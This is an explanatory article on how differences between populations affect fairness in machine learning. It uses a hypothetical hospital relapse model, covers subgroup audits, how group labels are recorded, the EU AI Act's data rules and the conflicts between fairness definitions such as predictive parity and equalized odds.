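# Handling differences between populations in fair machine learning

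## What population heterogeneity is and why fairness depends on it

Fair machine learning is the field of computer science that studies how automated decisions treat different people and how to build systems that treat them justly. Much of its difficulty comes from population heterogeneity, meaning differences between the people a system serves that change its data, its errors or what counts as a good outcome. The patients of a single hospital differ in age, ethnicity, how far away they live and how completely earlier doctors recorded their illnesses. Each of these dimensions is an axis, and people who share a value on an axis form a group, such as women on the axis of gender or rural patients on the axis of residence. When these differences affect a model's performance, as they often do, one average can't describe how well it serves everyone, and a model with a good average can be nearly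 useless to a particular group.

### A follow-up program in two hospitals

Suppose a regional health service runs a city hospital and a rural hospital. Its patients belong to two groups, A and B, which might be ethnic communities. Some patients relapse within a month of going home, and the service has a follow-up program of nurse calls and home visits to prevent that. The program cannot include everyone, so the service wants a model to select the patients most likely to relapse.

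Such a model is a classifier, a rule that takes what the hospital knows about a person and returns a yes or a no. Most classifiers first compute a score, here an estimate of the patient's probability of relapse, and answer yes when the score exceeds a fixed threshold. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives one half as the best threshold when both kinds of mistake do equal harm. For a follow-up program that is surely too high, since a missed relapse does more harm than an unneeded visit. Suppose it does four times the harm, and a visit reliably prevents a relapse. Selecting a patient with relapse probability r then prevents an expected harm of 4r and causes an expected harm of 1 − r. The service should therefore select patients when 4r > 1 − r, which means when their risk is above 20%.

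Before starting the program, the service tests the model on last year's records of 1,000 patients. Old records are suitable because the program cannot have changed who relapsed. The figures are hypothetical.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Relapsed, model says yes | 144 | 10 | 154 |
| Relapsed, model says no | 36 | 40 | 76 |
| Stayed well, model says yes | 18 | 6 | 24 |
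| Stayed well, model says no | 702 | 44 | 746 |
| Base rate | 20% | 50% | 23% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 20% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 12% | 3.1% |
| Positive predictive value | 89% | 63% | 87% |
| Accuracy | 94% | 54% | 90% |

The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the outcome. The true positive rate is the share of patients who relapse that the model selects, so it is higher when the model misses fewer of them. The false positive rate is the share of patients who would have stayed well that the model wrongly selects. Positive predictive value is the share of selected patients who relapse, which in group B is 10 of 16. It depends on the base rate as well as on the model, so two groups with identical true and false positive rates will have different positive predictive values if relapse is more common in one of them.

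The model's accuracy, the share of all patients it classifies correctly, is 90%. This average weights each group by its size (0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54% = 90%), so group B can never change it by more than ten points, however badly the model performs for its members. The model classifies only 54 of the 100 people in group B correctly, and a rule that selected none of them would have been correct for 50. Of the 84 people in group B whom the model passed over, 40 (48%) relapsed, although it had put the risk for each of them at 20% or less. The scores themselves are too low for these patients, and changing the threshold would not correct them.

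Something similar happens in real systems. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used most of a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays to train a model to recognize an enlarged heart. Its accuracy on the test images was 87% overall, 88% for men and 87% for women, which would satisfy most audits by sex. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the test images into 15 subgroups, based on visual features and the model's predictions. In one subgroup, accuracy was 61% because the model labeled nearly every image positive. It caught 98% of the enlarged hearts in that subgroup but cleared only 2% of the images without one.

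That figure should be discounted somewhat, because an algorithm that sees the model's predictions can group its confident positive calls into one cluster, where false alarms will almost inevitably concentrate. A less dramatic subgroup may be more worrying. Among images that came disproportionately from men and from people with a high body mass index, accuracy was 89%, slightly above average, but the model detected only about 10% of the enlarged hearts (give or take ten points), compared with 47% overall. This failure shows up in the subgroup's true positive rate but not in its accuracy.

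### Groups, contexts and data sources

A health service can know that a group fares badly without knowing why. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, ask analysts to specify which unit differs (a person, a group, a site), what about it varies, how that variation is structured, and what the analysis is meant to estimate. They write the parameters for unit r as θ<sub>r</sub> = θ<sub>0</sub> + δ<sub>r</sub>, where θ<sub>0</sub> is shared by all units and δ<sub>r</sub> is the unit's departure from it. Setting every departure to zero gives one model for everybody, which can be wrong for any unit that departs. If the departures are left free, each unit gets its own model, but many of these models will be based on too little data. Whether a departure matters depends on the question. For instance, a group at high risk of relapse may not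 necessarily benefit more than others from a home visit.

In the follow-up program, some differences between groups persist wherever patients are treated. Patients in group B may relapse more often than those in group A at both hospitals, or the same symptom may signal a higher risk for them.

Populations also differ in context, meaning the place, institution, laws and customs in which a service uses its model. Context can change what an outcome means. Daggy, Perkins and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Rural Versus Urban Residence on Risk of Unplanned Readmission*, followed 99,557 older American veterans after discharge from 120 hospitals. Within 30 days, rural patients had a 5% lower risk of readmission than urban patients and a 20% higher risk of death, though the readmission difference was only borderline statistically significant and the mortality difference was clearer. Only 18%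 of the rural patients lived within half an hour's drive of a veterans' medical center, against 80% of the urban patients. If the health service trains its model to predict readmission because its records contain readmissions, the model may rank rural patients as slightly safer even though they are more likely to die.

Spending can also understate a population's need for care. Medicare, the US public insurer for older and disabled people, adjusts payments with a score that predicts each person's spending from age, sex and recorded diagnoses. Parikh, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Unfairness toward rural beneficiaries in Medicare's hierarchical conditions categories score*, examined 4.2 million people and found that rural patients cost less on average than urban ones ($8,641 a year against $9,171) but died more often (4.25% against 3.80%). When they used the same diagnoses to predict deaths,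 17% more rural patients and 4% fewer urban patients died than predicted. Rural patients' lower spending looks like lower need, but it is probably due in part to poor access to care.

A data source is the hospital, agency, device or survey that a set of records comes from. Records from different sources can differ even when the people they describe do not. Bi and colleagues point out, for example, that two hospitals may measure the same variable under different protocols. Surveys can also misrecord whose answers they contain. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalized Indian communities for *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021). A few described door-to-door surveys in which the head of the household, typically a man, answered for the women. The survey takers recorded his answers as the women's, so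 collecting more such records would not add the women's own answers.

In practice, these differences occur together. Rural patients who rarely see a doctor (a difference in context) have fewer diagnosis codes in their records (a difference in the data source), so a model treats them as a healthier group.

### Three axes that interact

*Unraveling the Interconnected Axes of Heterogeneity in Machine Learning* (Molamohammadi, Le Roux and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three axes of heterogeneity. It uses "axis" more broadly than above, to mean a kind of condition that shapes a whole machine learning project.

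Data composition covers who appears in the data, how reliable the records are, and how the data change from place to place. Resources include computing power, money, and people such as medical experts, annotators and social workers. One example is Colors of Covid, a community project that surveyed Black, Indigenous and other people of color about the pandemic. People from different cultures responded differently to the question "Have you ever experienced trauma?", and a small community may be unable to pay staff who can word such a question well. The remaining axis, which combines values, culture and regulation, determines what the model should aim at, what counts as fair, which data the law lets anyone collect, and what explanation a patient can demand. In the follow-up program, the small number of group B records is an issue of data composition, the rural hospital's lack of a data scientist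 is one of resources, and whether places should go to the sickest patients or in equal shares to both hospitals is one of values.

Molamohammadi and colleagues mainly argue that these axes shape one another. For example, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a loan model that has no data on skin color but learns that people from a certain postal code tend to default. If most people there belong to one ethnic group, the model treats that group worse without any record of ethnicity. Auditors use the same correlation when they infer race from addresses to check for discrimination. Molamohammadi and colleagues warn that this inference may work in some places and fail in others, and that noticing the failure takes local expertise, which is itself a resource.

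An address can hint at caste, religion or class in India, but less dependably than in the West. Sambasivan and colleagues note that many Indian postal codes contain both slums and expensive houses, whereas a history of segregation left Western ones rather homogeneous. The same proxy can also mean different things within a country. One of their interviewees remarked that owning a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but a sign of wealth in a village. In the United States, a common method of guessing race is more likely to assign people to the locally predominant group when they live in a racially homogeneous postal code, according to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026). A fairness audit may therefore count a Black resident of a mostly white area as white.

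Another of their examples involves all the axes at once. In Open Images, a large public collection of labeled photographs, pictures of brides and grooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan are labeled less consistently than those from the United States and Australia. Labeling is expensive, so developers with limited resources give the work to poorly paid crowd workers, who recognize a wedding by the customs of their own culture and label the pictures accordingly.

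Molamohammadi and colleagues conclude from cases like these that research on each axis by itself leads to impractical solutions. They argue that real deployments involve several kinds of difference at once, while methods for one kind tend to assume that the others are absent. For example, adapting a large existing model to local data works only if the community can afford it, and joint training across institutions works only if they want roughly the same thing from the model.

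The reasoning is plausible, but they report no experiment. They do not compare a method that handles one axis with a method that handles several, or estimate how often single-axis methods fail and with what consequences. Their examples show that the axes interact, but not that solutions for one axis are impractical.

*Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* provides some empirical support, from a hospital network with one large site and two much smaller ones. Models from the large site ranked patients almost as well at the small sites, but their predicted risks matched the actual risks moderately less well. The usual remedy is to refit the model on local patients, but the small sites had too few of them. The data problem persisted because of a resource problem, as Molamohammadi and colleagues would expect. However, the study also found that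 data augmentation, which artificially enlarges a small dataset, can help, and this remedy addresses only the data axis. The study also covered only one network and did not test the role of values.

### Remove, respect or compensate

Even fully understanding why two groups differ doesn't settle what to do about the difference. In the hypothetical test, 50% of group B and 20% of group A relapsed. At least three explanations could account for this gap, and each calls for a different response.

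Perhaps the rural hospital, where most of group B goes, files planned check-ups as relapses. The gap is then a bias in the records, and the service should remove it. Much work on fairness treats group differences in general as biases to remove. This approach fits with formal equality, the principle of treating people consistently whatever their identity. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) endorses that principle for cases where no factual disparity or history of underrepresentation is relevant.

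Or perhaps many people in group B prefer to leave hospital early, recover among relatives, and come back if it goes badly. Molamohammadi and colleagues hold that some differences in data deserve respect because they partly reflect real diversity between cultures and institutions. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, think the field has neglected this possibility. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models that they reviewed, 32 took equal treatment of groups as the ideal. Yet an American employer who bans headwear can forbid a baseball cap but may have to allow a hijab. The paper also separates descriptive questions, which facts can answer, from normative questions, which need a stated value. Its evidence concerns language models, but the distinction also applies to the hospital. Whether group B relapses more often is a descriptive question,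 and whether it should get more home visits is a normative one.

In the third story, the region spent decades closing clinics in the districts where group B lives. The difference is real, but it would be perverse to respect it as diversity. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) uses predictive policing to illustrate the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman's idea of compounding injustice. Unjust housing policies and economic exclusion helped produce unequal crime data, and an algorithm that uses those data to direct patrols adds a second injustice to the first. The paper also reports Lazar and Stone's view that an identical gap in error rates is morally worse where the disadvantaged group suffers deeper background injustice. If they are right, nobody can judge the gap between groups A and B from the table alone.

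India's constitution provides for a strong form of compensation called reservations. These quotas began as a remedy for Dalits, whom the caste order ranks lowest, and Adivasis, the country's indigenous peoples. Nearly everyone Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed brought up these quotas as a technique for algorithmic fairness. Such remedies are hard to transfer. Molamohammadi and colleagues note that measures for Indigenous communities in North America cannot simply be copied elsewhere, because both the history and the make-up of the population differ.

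People disagree about compensating disadvantaged groups, partly because they disagree about facts. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), conservatives and members of the dominant racial group tended to see algorithms that favor disadvantaged groups as another form of unjustified discrimination, partly because they believed less in historical injustice. Evidence about the past might narrow that disagreement, but it would not settle how much compensation is owed today.

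If the gap comes from misfiled check-ups, the health service should correct the records, and reserving places for group B would be a mistake. If the gap reflects how people choose to recover, the model should take account of it, and the service should check the model's errors in each group. If the gap comes from closed clinics, the service has a reason to give group B extra places even when an accurate model would not. Which fairness definition to adopt, whether the model may use group membership and how to train it all depend on the cause of the gap, and there may be more than one.

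## Choosing which groups to represent and how to record them

The hypothetical health service already had groups A and B in its records, but most developers must choose their groups, and that choice limits which failures they can find. A sensible procedure is to start from the harm they want to detect, list the axes along which it could fall unevenly in their setting, decide how finely to divide each axis, and work out how they will know who belongs to which group. In practice, many teams start with whatever labels their data happen to contain.

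### From a harm to a list of axes

In *Identities are not Interchangeable*, Wang (2025) uses the example of a chatbot that teaches introductory algebra in English. The chatbot might treat boys and girls differently, so the natural test for gender is whether its answers stay the same when the student's gender changes. Identical answers may be the wrong goal for race, because word problems that fit a student's culture and language can help with learning. Age matters because adolescents need material suitable for school, which adult learners might find childish. Learning ability probably matters most, while sexual orientation and marital status can be left out.

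In the follow-up program, the main harm is that a patient who will relapse gets no visit. This is most likely when the records understate a patient's risk, so besides ethnicity the service should consider distance from a clinic, insurance, and how long the patient has been in its records. The choice of groups depends on the harm. If the service worried instead that visits fail to help the people who receive them, it might first ask whether patient and nurse share a language.

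### Crenshaw's argument for combining axes

The case for looking at combinations of axes comes from law. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), the American legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw discussed a group of Black women who sued General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, so when it later laid off workers by seniority, they lost their jobs. The court refused to treat Black women as a separate class. It found no sex discrimination, since the company had hired white women before 1964, and it suggested that the plaintiffs join their race claim to another lawsuit. Crenshaw argued that courts had modeled sex discrimination on the experience of white women and race discrimination on that of Black men, so they protected Black women only to the extent that their experience matched one or the other.

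Crenshaw named this idea intersectionality. Wang stresses that the harm at an intersection can be distinct, so nobody would find it by studying racism and sexism separately and adding up the results.

Auditors repeat the court's mistake when they only compare women with men and Black people with white people. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022) looked at 26 widely cited papers that proposed fairness algorithms. Only 16 of the papers proposed algorithms that could handle more than two groups, and only seven of those 16 reported results on more than one axis.

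Crossing every axis with every other doesn't work either, because it leaves too few people in each group to measure much. If the health service combined two ethnic groups, two hospitals, two sexes, four age bands and the need for an interpreter, it would have 64 intersectional groups, with an average of fewer than 16 of its 1,000 patients in each. Wang replies that the number of groups becomes unmanageable only in the abstract. Crenshaw made the original argument with two races and two sexes because those were the groups she needed to make it. By the same reasoning, the health service should examine older rural patients in group B if it has a specific reason to think the model fails them, such as their distance from a clinic combined with sparse records.

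### Why one axis cannot stand in for another

Technical papers on fairness often use a letter for the protected attribute and define it as "e.g., race or gender", as though the method would work the same way for either. Wang argues that anyone who applies a method developed for one attribute to another should justify doing so.

One difference between attributes is how they change over time. Age changes predictably, so a date of birth only needs to be recorded once. Gender can change unpredictably. A person's race usually doesn't change, but how people classify it depends on where they are and who is asking. An old record may therefore be accurate for one attribute and out of date for another.

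Groups also differ in legal status. When an American government body classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. For gender, they require only an important interest and a rule substantially related to it. These differences affect whether a model may use a group label and which comparisons are worth making. The main American law against age discrimination in employment protects people from the age of 40, yet Wang describes a popular test of language models that compares people over 60 with people under 60. Protected attributes also vary by country. South Africa's include HIV status, and New Zealand's include political opinion.

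Standard categories also leave people out, for reasons that differ between race and gender. Sorting Americans into Black and white omits about 11% of them, and sorting them into men and women omits 1–2%. An analyst might reasonably count a multiracial person in two racial groups, but counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman would misdescribe them, since the non-binary category exists for people who fit neither.

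Wang gives the example of a benchmark for stereotypes in language models. Its creators began with 16 stereotypes documented in earlier research, such as that women should not be in science and engineering and that Asians are bad at driving. To enlarge the dataset, they applied every stereotype to every group on their list. As a result, a model's score depends partly on stereotypes that hardly anyone holds, such as "Asians should not be in the STEM fields." The familiar American stereotype is closer to the opposite.

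These examples show that careless transfer can produce nonsense, but not how often it does. Wang cites more systematic evidence from hate speech detection, where methods built for a particular axis or group outperform generic ones. Wang also concedes that a measure of wage gaps works for most groups, and that adding a disability label to an existing audit may be the only way anyone looks at disability. These concessions don't undermine the conclusion, because Wang asks for a reason each time a method is transferred and doesn't require a new method for each axis.

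### Which groups healthcare researchers choose

*Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI from 2020 to 2024. Of these studies, 90% defined groups by demographic variables, 19% by socioeconomic variables, 14% by clinical variables, and 5% by variables about the institution or its equipment, with some using more than one type. Sex appeared in 67% of the studies and race or ethnicity in 64%, but insurance in only 8% and income in 7%. None used disability, even though many laws protect it, or limited English proficiency.

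The sample is skewed because the search required the phrase "bias mitigation" and covered one archive of biomedical papers. It probably missed work by hospital researchers who compare scanners or disease types without calling it fairness. A count also cannot show that the chosen groups were the wrong ones. As evidence of that, Mahamadou and colleagues cite other researchers' test of a commercial breast cancer screening system, which performed evenly across race, ethnicity and age but worse for some groups defined by features of the image or the disease.

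They also looked for groups by asking people. At Stanford's hospital system, they asked about three AI tools in individual interviews with 20 clinicians, developers, patients and others, and in two focus groups of four patients each. One question was whether any patients or clinicians "might be more likely to be harmed than others". The answers yielded 11 groups at risk. For a tool that reads heart tracings, a developer named young Black athletes, in whom a pattern that usually suggests disease can be completely normal.

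Another tool, which closely resembles the follow-up program, predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, so that staff can offer them help with the move home. Patients and staff worried about people with limited English, who may not understand their discharge instructions, and about people without stable housing or insurance. One patient worried about people whose earlier care was outside Stanford, because the training data contained few of them. A developer reported that earlier versions had done worse for patients who were frail or had diabetes or mental illness.

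Apart from the developer's report, these are informed suspicions rather than measured failures, and all of them come from one institution. They are still a better starting list than sex and race alone, and interviews on this scale require few resources. The health service could hold similar interviews with nurses and patients at both hospitals before deciding what to record.

### Caste, religion and region in India

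Categories from one country can miss the groups that matter most in another. American racial categories would put nearly everyone in India into one group, so an audit by race would have nothing to compare. It would not detect a model that worked poorly for Dalits or Adivasis, who together make up about a quarter of the population and whom Indian law protects from discrimination.

Even an axis that exists everywhere, such as religion, can need different groups in different countries. Wang notes that a minority religion in one country may be the majority in another. Muslims are about 14% of India's population and the overwhelming majority in neighboring Pakistan, so a test designed around the disadvantage of Muslims in one country would be misleading in the other. Region of origin also matters within India. People from the northeastern states face racist slurs and attacks elsewhere in the country,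 but an auditor who records only nationality would not identify them as a group.

Researchers often import American categories because so much fairness research draws on American participants. Wang cites a survey of papers at a leading fairness conference, which found that 84% of the papers analyzed drew their participants from Western countries, and 63% from the United States alone. An Indian list of categories would not be universal either. Mahamadou and colleagues mention language and the urban-rural divide as important axes in Africa.

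### How finely to divide

Once the health service has chosen its axes, it must decide how many groups to distinguish on each. "Asian Pacific Islander" began in the late 1960s as a coalition of American communities, and it covers Japanese, Hmong, Cambodian, Indian and many other Americans. A model can work well on average for the whole category but fail one of these communities. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky tested fairness algorithms on data derived from the US census and found that some worked better with finer labels and others with coarser ones, in ways that were hard to predict. They recommend experimenting with the level of detail in training, but generally evaluating the finished model on every known group.

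This advice partly conflicts with Wang's later argument against measuring disparities across every available group, but the two seem to suit different purposes. A broad scan is useful for finding unexpected disparities, while a short list of groups, with reasons for including them, is better for deciding whether a model is acceptable. The service can do both if it records fine categories, because it can merge them later, whereas splitting a coarse category would mean asking patients again.

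Merging groups can change the result, so it should be done for a stated reason. Mahamadou and colleagues cite research in which small changes to the definition of racial groups doubled the measured disparity. Small size alone is a poor reason to merge or omit a group, though New York City lets auditors of hiring software omit any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. A group that is small nationally may be large locally. American Indians and Alaska Natives, for example, are about 3% of the US population but 22% of Alaska's. When a group is too small for statistics, interviews can still reveal how the system treats its members.

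### How to know who belongs to a group

The most direct way to record group membership is to ask people. Otherwise, the health service can infer membership from names, addresses or photographs, or use a proxy, which is a recorded fact that tends to accompany membership. It can also skip labels and use an algorithm to search for groups of patients on whom the model does badly.

| Method | Accuracy | Privacy | Consent |
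|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Best for how people see themselves, with gaps where they decline to answer | Creates a sensitive record about a named person | Clear, provided that refusing has no effect on care |
| Inference | Errors cluster in particular places and groups | Creates a sensitive guess, which may be wrong | Usually none |
| Proxy | Depends on local conditions | Needs no new record, but can expose the attribute | Given for another purpose, if at all |
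| Automatic discovery | Can locate errors, but not necessarily a recognizable social group | Needs no sensitive label | None |

Self-report is the best default, but it isn't always the right measure. "Race" can mean how people identify themselves, what they look like, or how others classify them. If the service suspects that staff take some patients' symptoms less seriously because of their appearance, the staff's classification is the one that matters. Self-reports also go out of date, so the service should date them and ask again about anything that changes, such as housing.

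Inference is cheap, and its errors can be insidious. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines surnames with addresses. With two groups, the calculation is:

odds of belonging to B = odds given the surname × (share of all B members who live in the district ÷ share of all A members who live there)

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname belong to group B, so the odds that someone with that surname belongs to B are 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. In a rural district with 10% of group B and 2% of group A, the odds rise fivefold to 3.3, a probability of 77%. In a city district with 0.5% of group B and 2% of group A, they fall to 0.17, a probability of 14%. If the service assigned each person to the more likely group, it would label a member of group B with this surname as B in the rural district and as A in the city district. The people it labeled B would be disproportionately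 rural, so some of the apparent gap between A and B would be a gap between country and city. The formula also assumes that surname and district are unrelated within each group, which would be false if, for example, one clan in group B settled in one valley.

Wang argues that guessing gender from a photograph can do a kind of harm that guessing age or race does not, because it can misgender people based on how they look.

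A proxy works when it is closely linked to the characteristic it stands for and someone checks that link locally. Interpreter use is a fair sign of limited proficiency in the hospital's language, but it misses patients whose relatives translate. Mahamadou and colleagues recommend adding routine fields for interpreter use, housing stability and preferred language for discharge instructions. Such fields often describe the cause of a harm more directly than ethnicity does.

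Automatic discovery can find failures that nobody thought to look for, such as the chest X-ray subgroup in which a model detected only about a tenth of enlarged hearts. Some methods cluster the cases, while others train a second model to find where the first one errs. A group found this way may have no name, and its members cannot object because they don't know they belong to it. An algorithm can also search only the variables it has, so if nobody recorded which patients could read their discharge instructions, it may not find the ones who couldn't. The health service would do best to ask people and use discovery as a supplement.

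### The objection to recording categories

Some people object to recording sensitive categories at all because they worry that official categories harden the divisions they describe. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, whose work Mahamadou and colleagues discuss, found 14 different racial schemes in 60 papers on algorithmic fairness and called the field "an emerging race-making institution". People also worry that such records could put those listed in physical danger. Before the Second World War, Dutch population registers listed religion, and the German occupiers used them to find Jews. Wang notes that leaked records of sexual orientation could similarly expose people to persecution in some countries today.

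The usual reply is that nobody can show that a group has been harmed without knowing who is in it. For example, none of the 73 healthcare studies used disability to define groups, so none of them could show whether a model failed disabled patients.

I think the reply succeeds against a blanket refusal to record, but it proves less than its defenders sometimes suppose.

An audit requires somebody to know which group some patients belong to for some length of time, but it doesn't require a permanent label in every patient's file. The health service could survey a sample of patients, store the answers separately from their medical files, and delete the answers after the audit. Where exposure could get someone killed, even this may be too risky, and interviews through a trusted community organization may be the only acceptable source of evidence.

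### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act regulates the choice of data and the use of sensitive records for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The data must have appropriate statistical properties for the people or groups on whom the provider (the system's developer) intends the system to be used. The data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting, as far as the system's purpose requires. Providers must look for biases likely to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them.

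If the follow-up program were in the EU and counted as high-risk, records from the city hospital alone would probably not be enough for a model meant for both hospitals. Article 10 lets a provider meet the standard by combining datasets. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122*, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, a provider that trains and tests on data reflecting the setting of use should be presumed to comply with the relevant data requirement. But Article 10 does not list groups or specify how finely to divide them, so most of the choices above remain with the provider.

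The fifth paragraph of Article 10 used to let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that paragraph with a broader permission in a new Article 4a, which also applies to organizations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The permission covers the "special categories" of EU data protection law, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not age, income or place of residence.

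The permission also applies only when processing is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, are inadequate for the task. The organization must restrict reuse and access, apply strong security, keep the data from other parties, and document why it needed them. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The European Commission had proposed a looser test of necessity, but lawmakers restored the strict one, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains.

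Some of these safeguards make auditing harder. If the two hospitals were separate legal bodies, the ban on access by other parties could prevent them from pooling ethnicity records for a joint check under this permission. If a corrected bias came back a year later, the service might have to collect the labels again to detect it.

As of December 2026, the permission in Article 4a applies, but the duties in Article 10 do not yet. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, and Article 4a belongs to a chapter that already applies. Article 10 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems connected with the regulated products in Annex I, which include medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly. However,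 providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

The technical standards meant to explain how to comply are also late. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, covering quality management, had been published, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps updated. A draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment that month. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, expects it to help determine how developers test for bias under Article 10 and what counts as fair.

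## Choosing a fairness definition when groups differ

Once the health service has decided which groups to compare, it must decide what should be equal between them. Beretta, Santangelo and colleagues (2019) list 16 definitions of fairness in *The invisible power of fairness. How machine learning shapes democracy*. No realistic model can satisfy all 16 when relapse is more common in one group than in another. Most of the debate concerns five of them.

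In the formulas below, D = 1 means the service selects a patient, Y = 1 means the patient relapses, S is the model's score, and P<sub>A</sub> and P<sub>B</sub> are probabilities within groups A and B.

### Five definitions and what they assume

Under demographic parity, the service selects the same share of every group:

P<sub>A</sub>(D = 1) = P<sub>B</sub>(D = 1)

Demographic parity ignores who relapses. The model in the hypothetical test selected 18% of group A and 16% of group B, so it nearly passes, although it missed most of the relapses in group B. A perfect model would fail, because it would select 20% of group A and 50% of group B. Demographic parity makes most sense if the gap in recorded relapses is an error or comes from an injustice that the service doesn't want to pass on. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to hiring and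 admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P<sub>A</sub>(D = 1 | Y = y) = P<sub>B</sub>(D = 1 | Y = y), for y = 1 and y = 0

Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced this definition in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), along with a weaker version, equal opportunity, which covers only the true positive rate. A perfect model satisfies the definition even when base rates differ, as *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) points out. The definition assumes that the groups really relapse at different rates and that the records reflect this accurately. Unequal selection is then acceptable, but a patient's chance of being misclassified shouldn't depend on group.

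Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values:

P<sub>A</sub>(Y = 1 | D = 1) = P<sub>B</sub>(Y = 1 | D = 1)

A selected patient is then equally likely to relapse whichever group they belong to. Calibration within groups applies a similar idea to the score, for every value s and every group g:

P<sub>g</sub>(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

Calibration within groups requires that, in each group, about 30% of the patients with a score of 30% relapse. Multicalibration extends this requirement to a large family of overlapping groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) observe in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if calibration fails, a nurse who knows this has a reason to treat two patients with the same score differently. Both rules rely on the recorded outcomes as heavily as equalized odds does. Under both, a real difference in risk is a legitimate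 reason for the groups to have different error rates.

Calibration doesn't guarantee predictive parity. Suppose the service selects everyone with a calibrated risk above 20%, and the selected patients mostly have risks near 30% in group A and near 70% in group B. The positive predictive values will then be about 30% and 70%. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives a method for turning group-calibrated scores into decisions with equal predictive values. If the scores are slightly miscalibrated, the resulting gap between the groups' predictive values is at most twice the largest calibration error.

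Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed it in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011): people who are similar with respect to a task should receive similar treatment. For any two patients i and j,

D(M(i), M(j)) ≤ d(i, j)

Here d is the distance between the patients, from 0 to 1, and M(i) gives the probabilities of each decision for patient i. D (now a function) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If two patients are 0.1 apart, their chances of a home visit can differ by at most ten percentage points. A strict cutoff usually breaks this rule, since it gives a visit to a patient with a risk of 20.1% but not to one with a risk of 19.9%.

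Individual fairness assumes no particular reason why groups differ, because its requirements depend on how someone defines the distance d. Dwork and colleagues proved that it yields demographic parity only when the two groups are distributed similarly under that distance. For other cases, they propose ways to enforce parity while preserving as much individual fairness as possible, which they call "fair affirmative action". *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes that the people who set the policy must define the distance, which is not simple. If the health service measured similarity by recorded diagnoses, a sick rural patient with sparse records would count as similar to a healthy city patient, and the rule would require similar treatment for both.

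### Why the definitions conflict

Take a group of N patients with base rate p. The number of relapses is pN, so the model correctly selects TPR × pN patients. With a positive predictive value of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong selections for every correct one. Dividing the wrong selections by the (1 − p)N patients who stay well gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

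Nothing here depends on how the model works. If two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. With 1,000 patients in each group, and both TPR and PPV at 0.8, the numbers are:

| | Group B | Group A |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Patients who relapse | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly selected | 400 | 160 |
| Selected in total | 500 | 200 |
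| Wrongly selected | 100 | 40 |
| Patients who stay well | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Chouldechova used this identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, which developed the score, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Both claims were accurate. In the 6,150 Florida records that Chouldechova analyzed, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a score with equal predictive values had to have unequal error rates.

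Chouldechova's result shows that when base rates differ, no yes-or-no classifier with predictive parity can also have equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives two exceptions, equal base rates and a perfect classifier. The identity behind the result also allows a third, a model that never selects a healthy patient. Such a model has a PPV of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, even if it misses half the relapses in each, though few real models come close to this.

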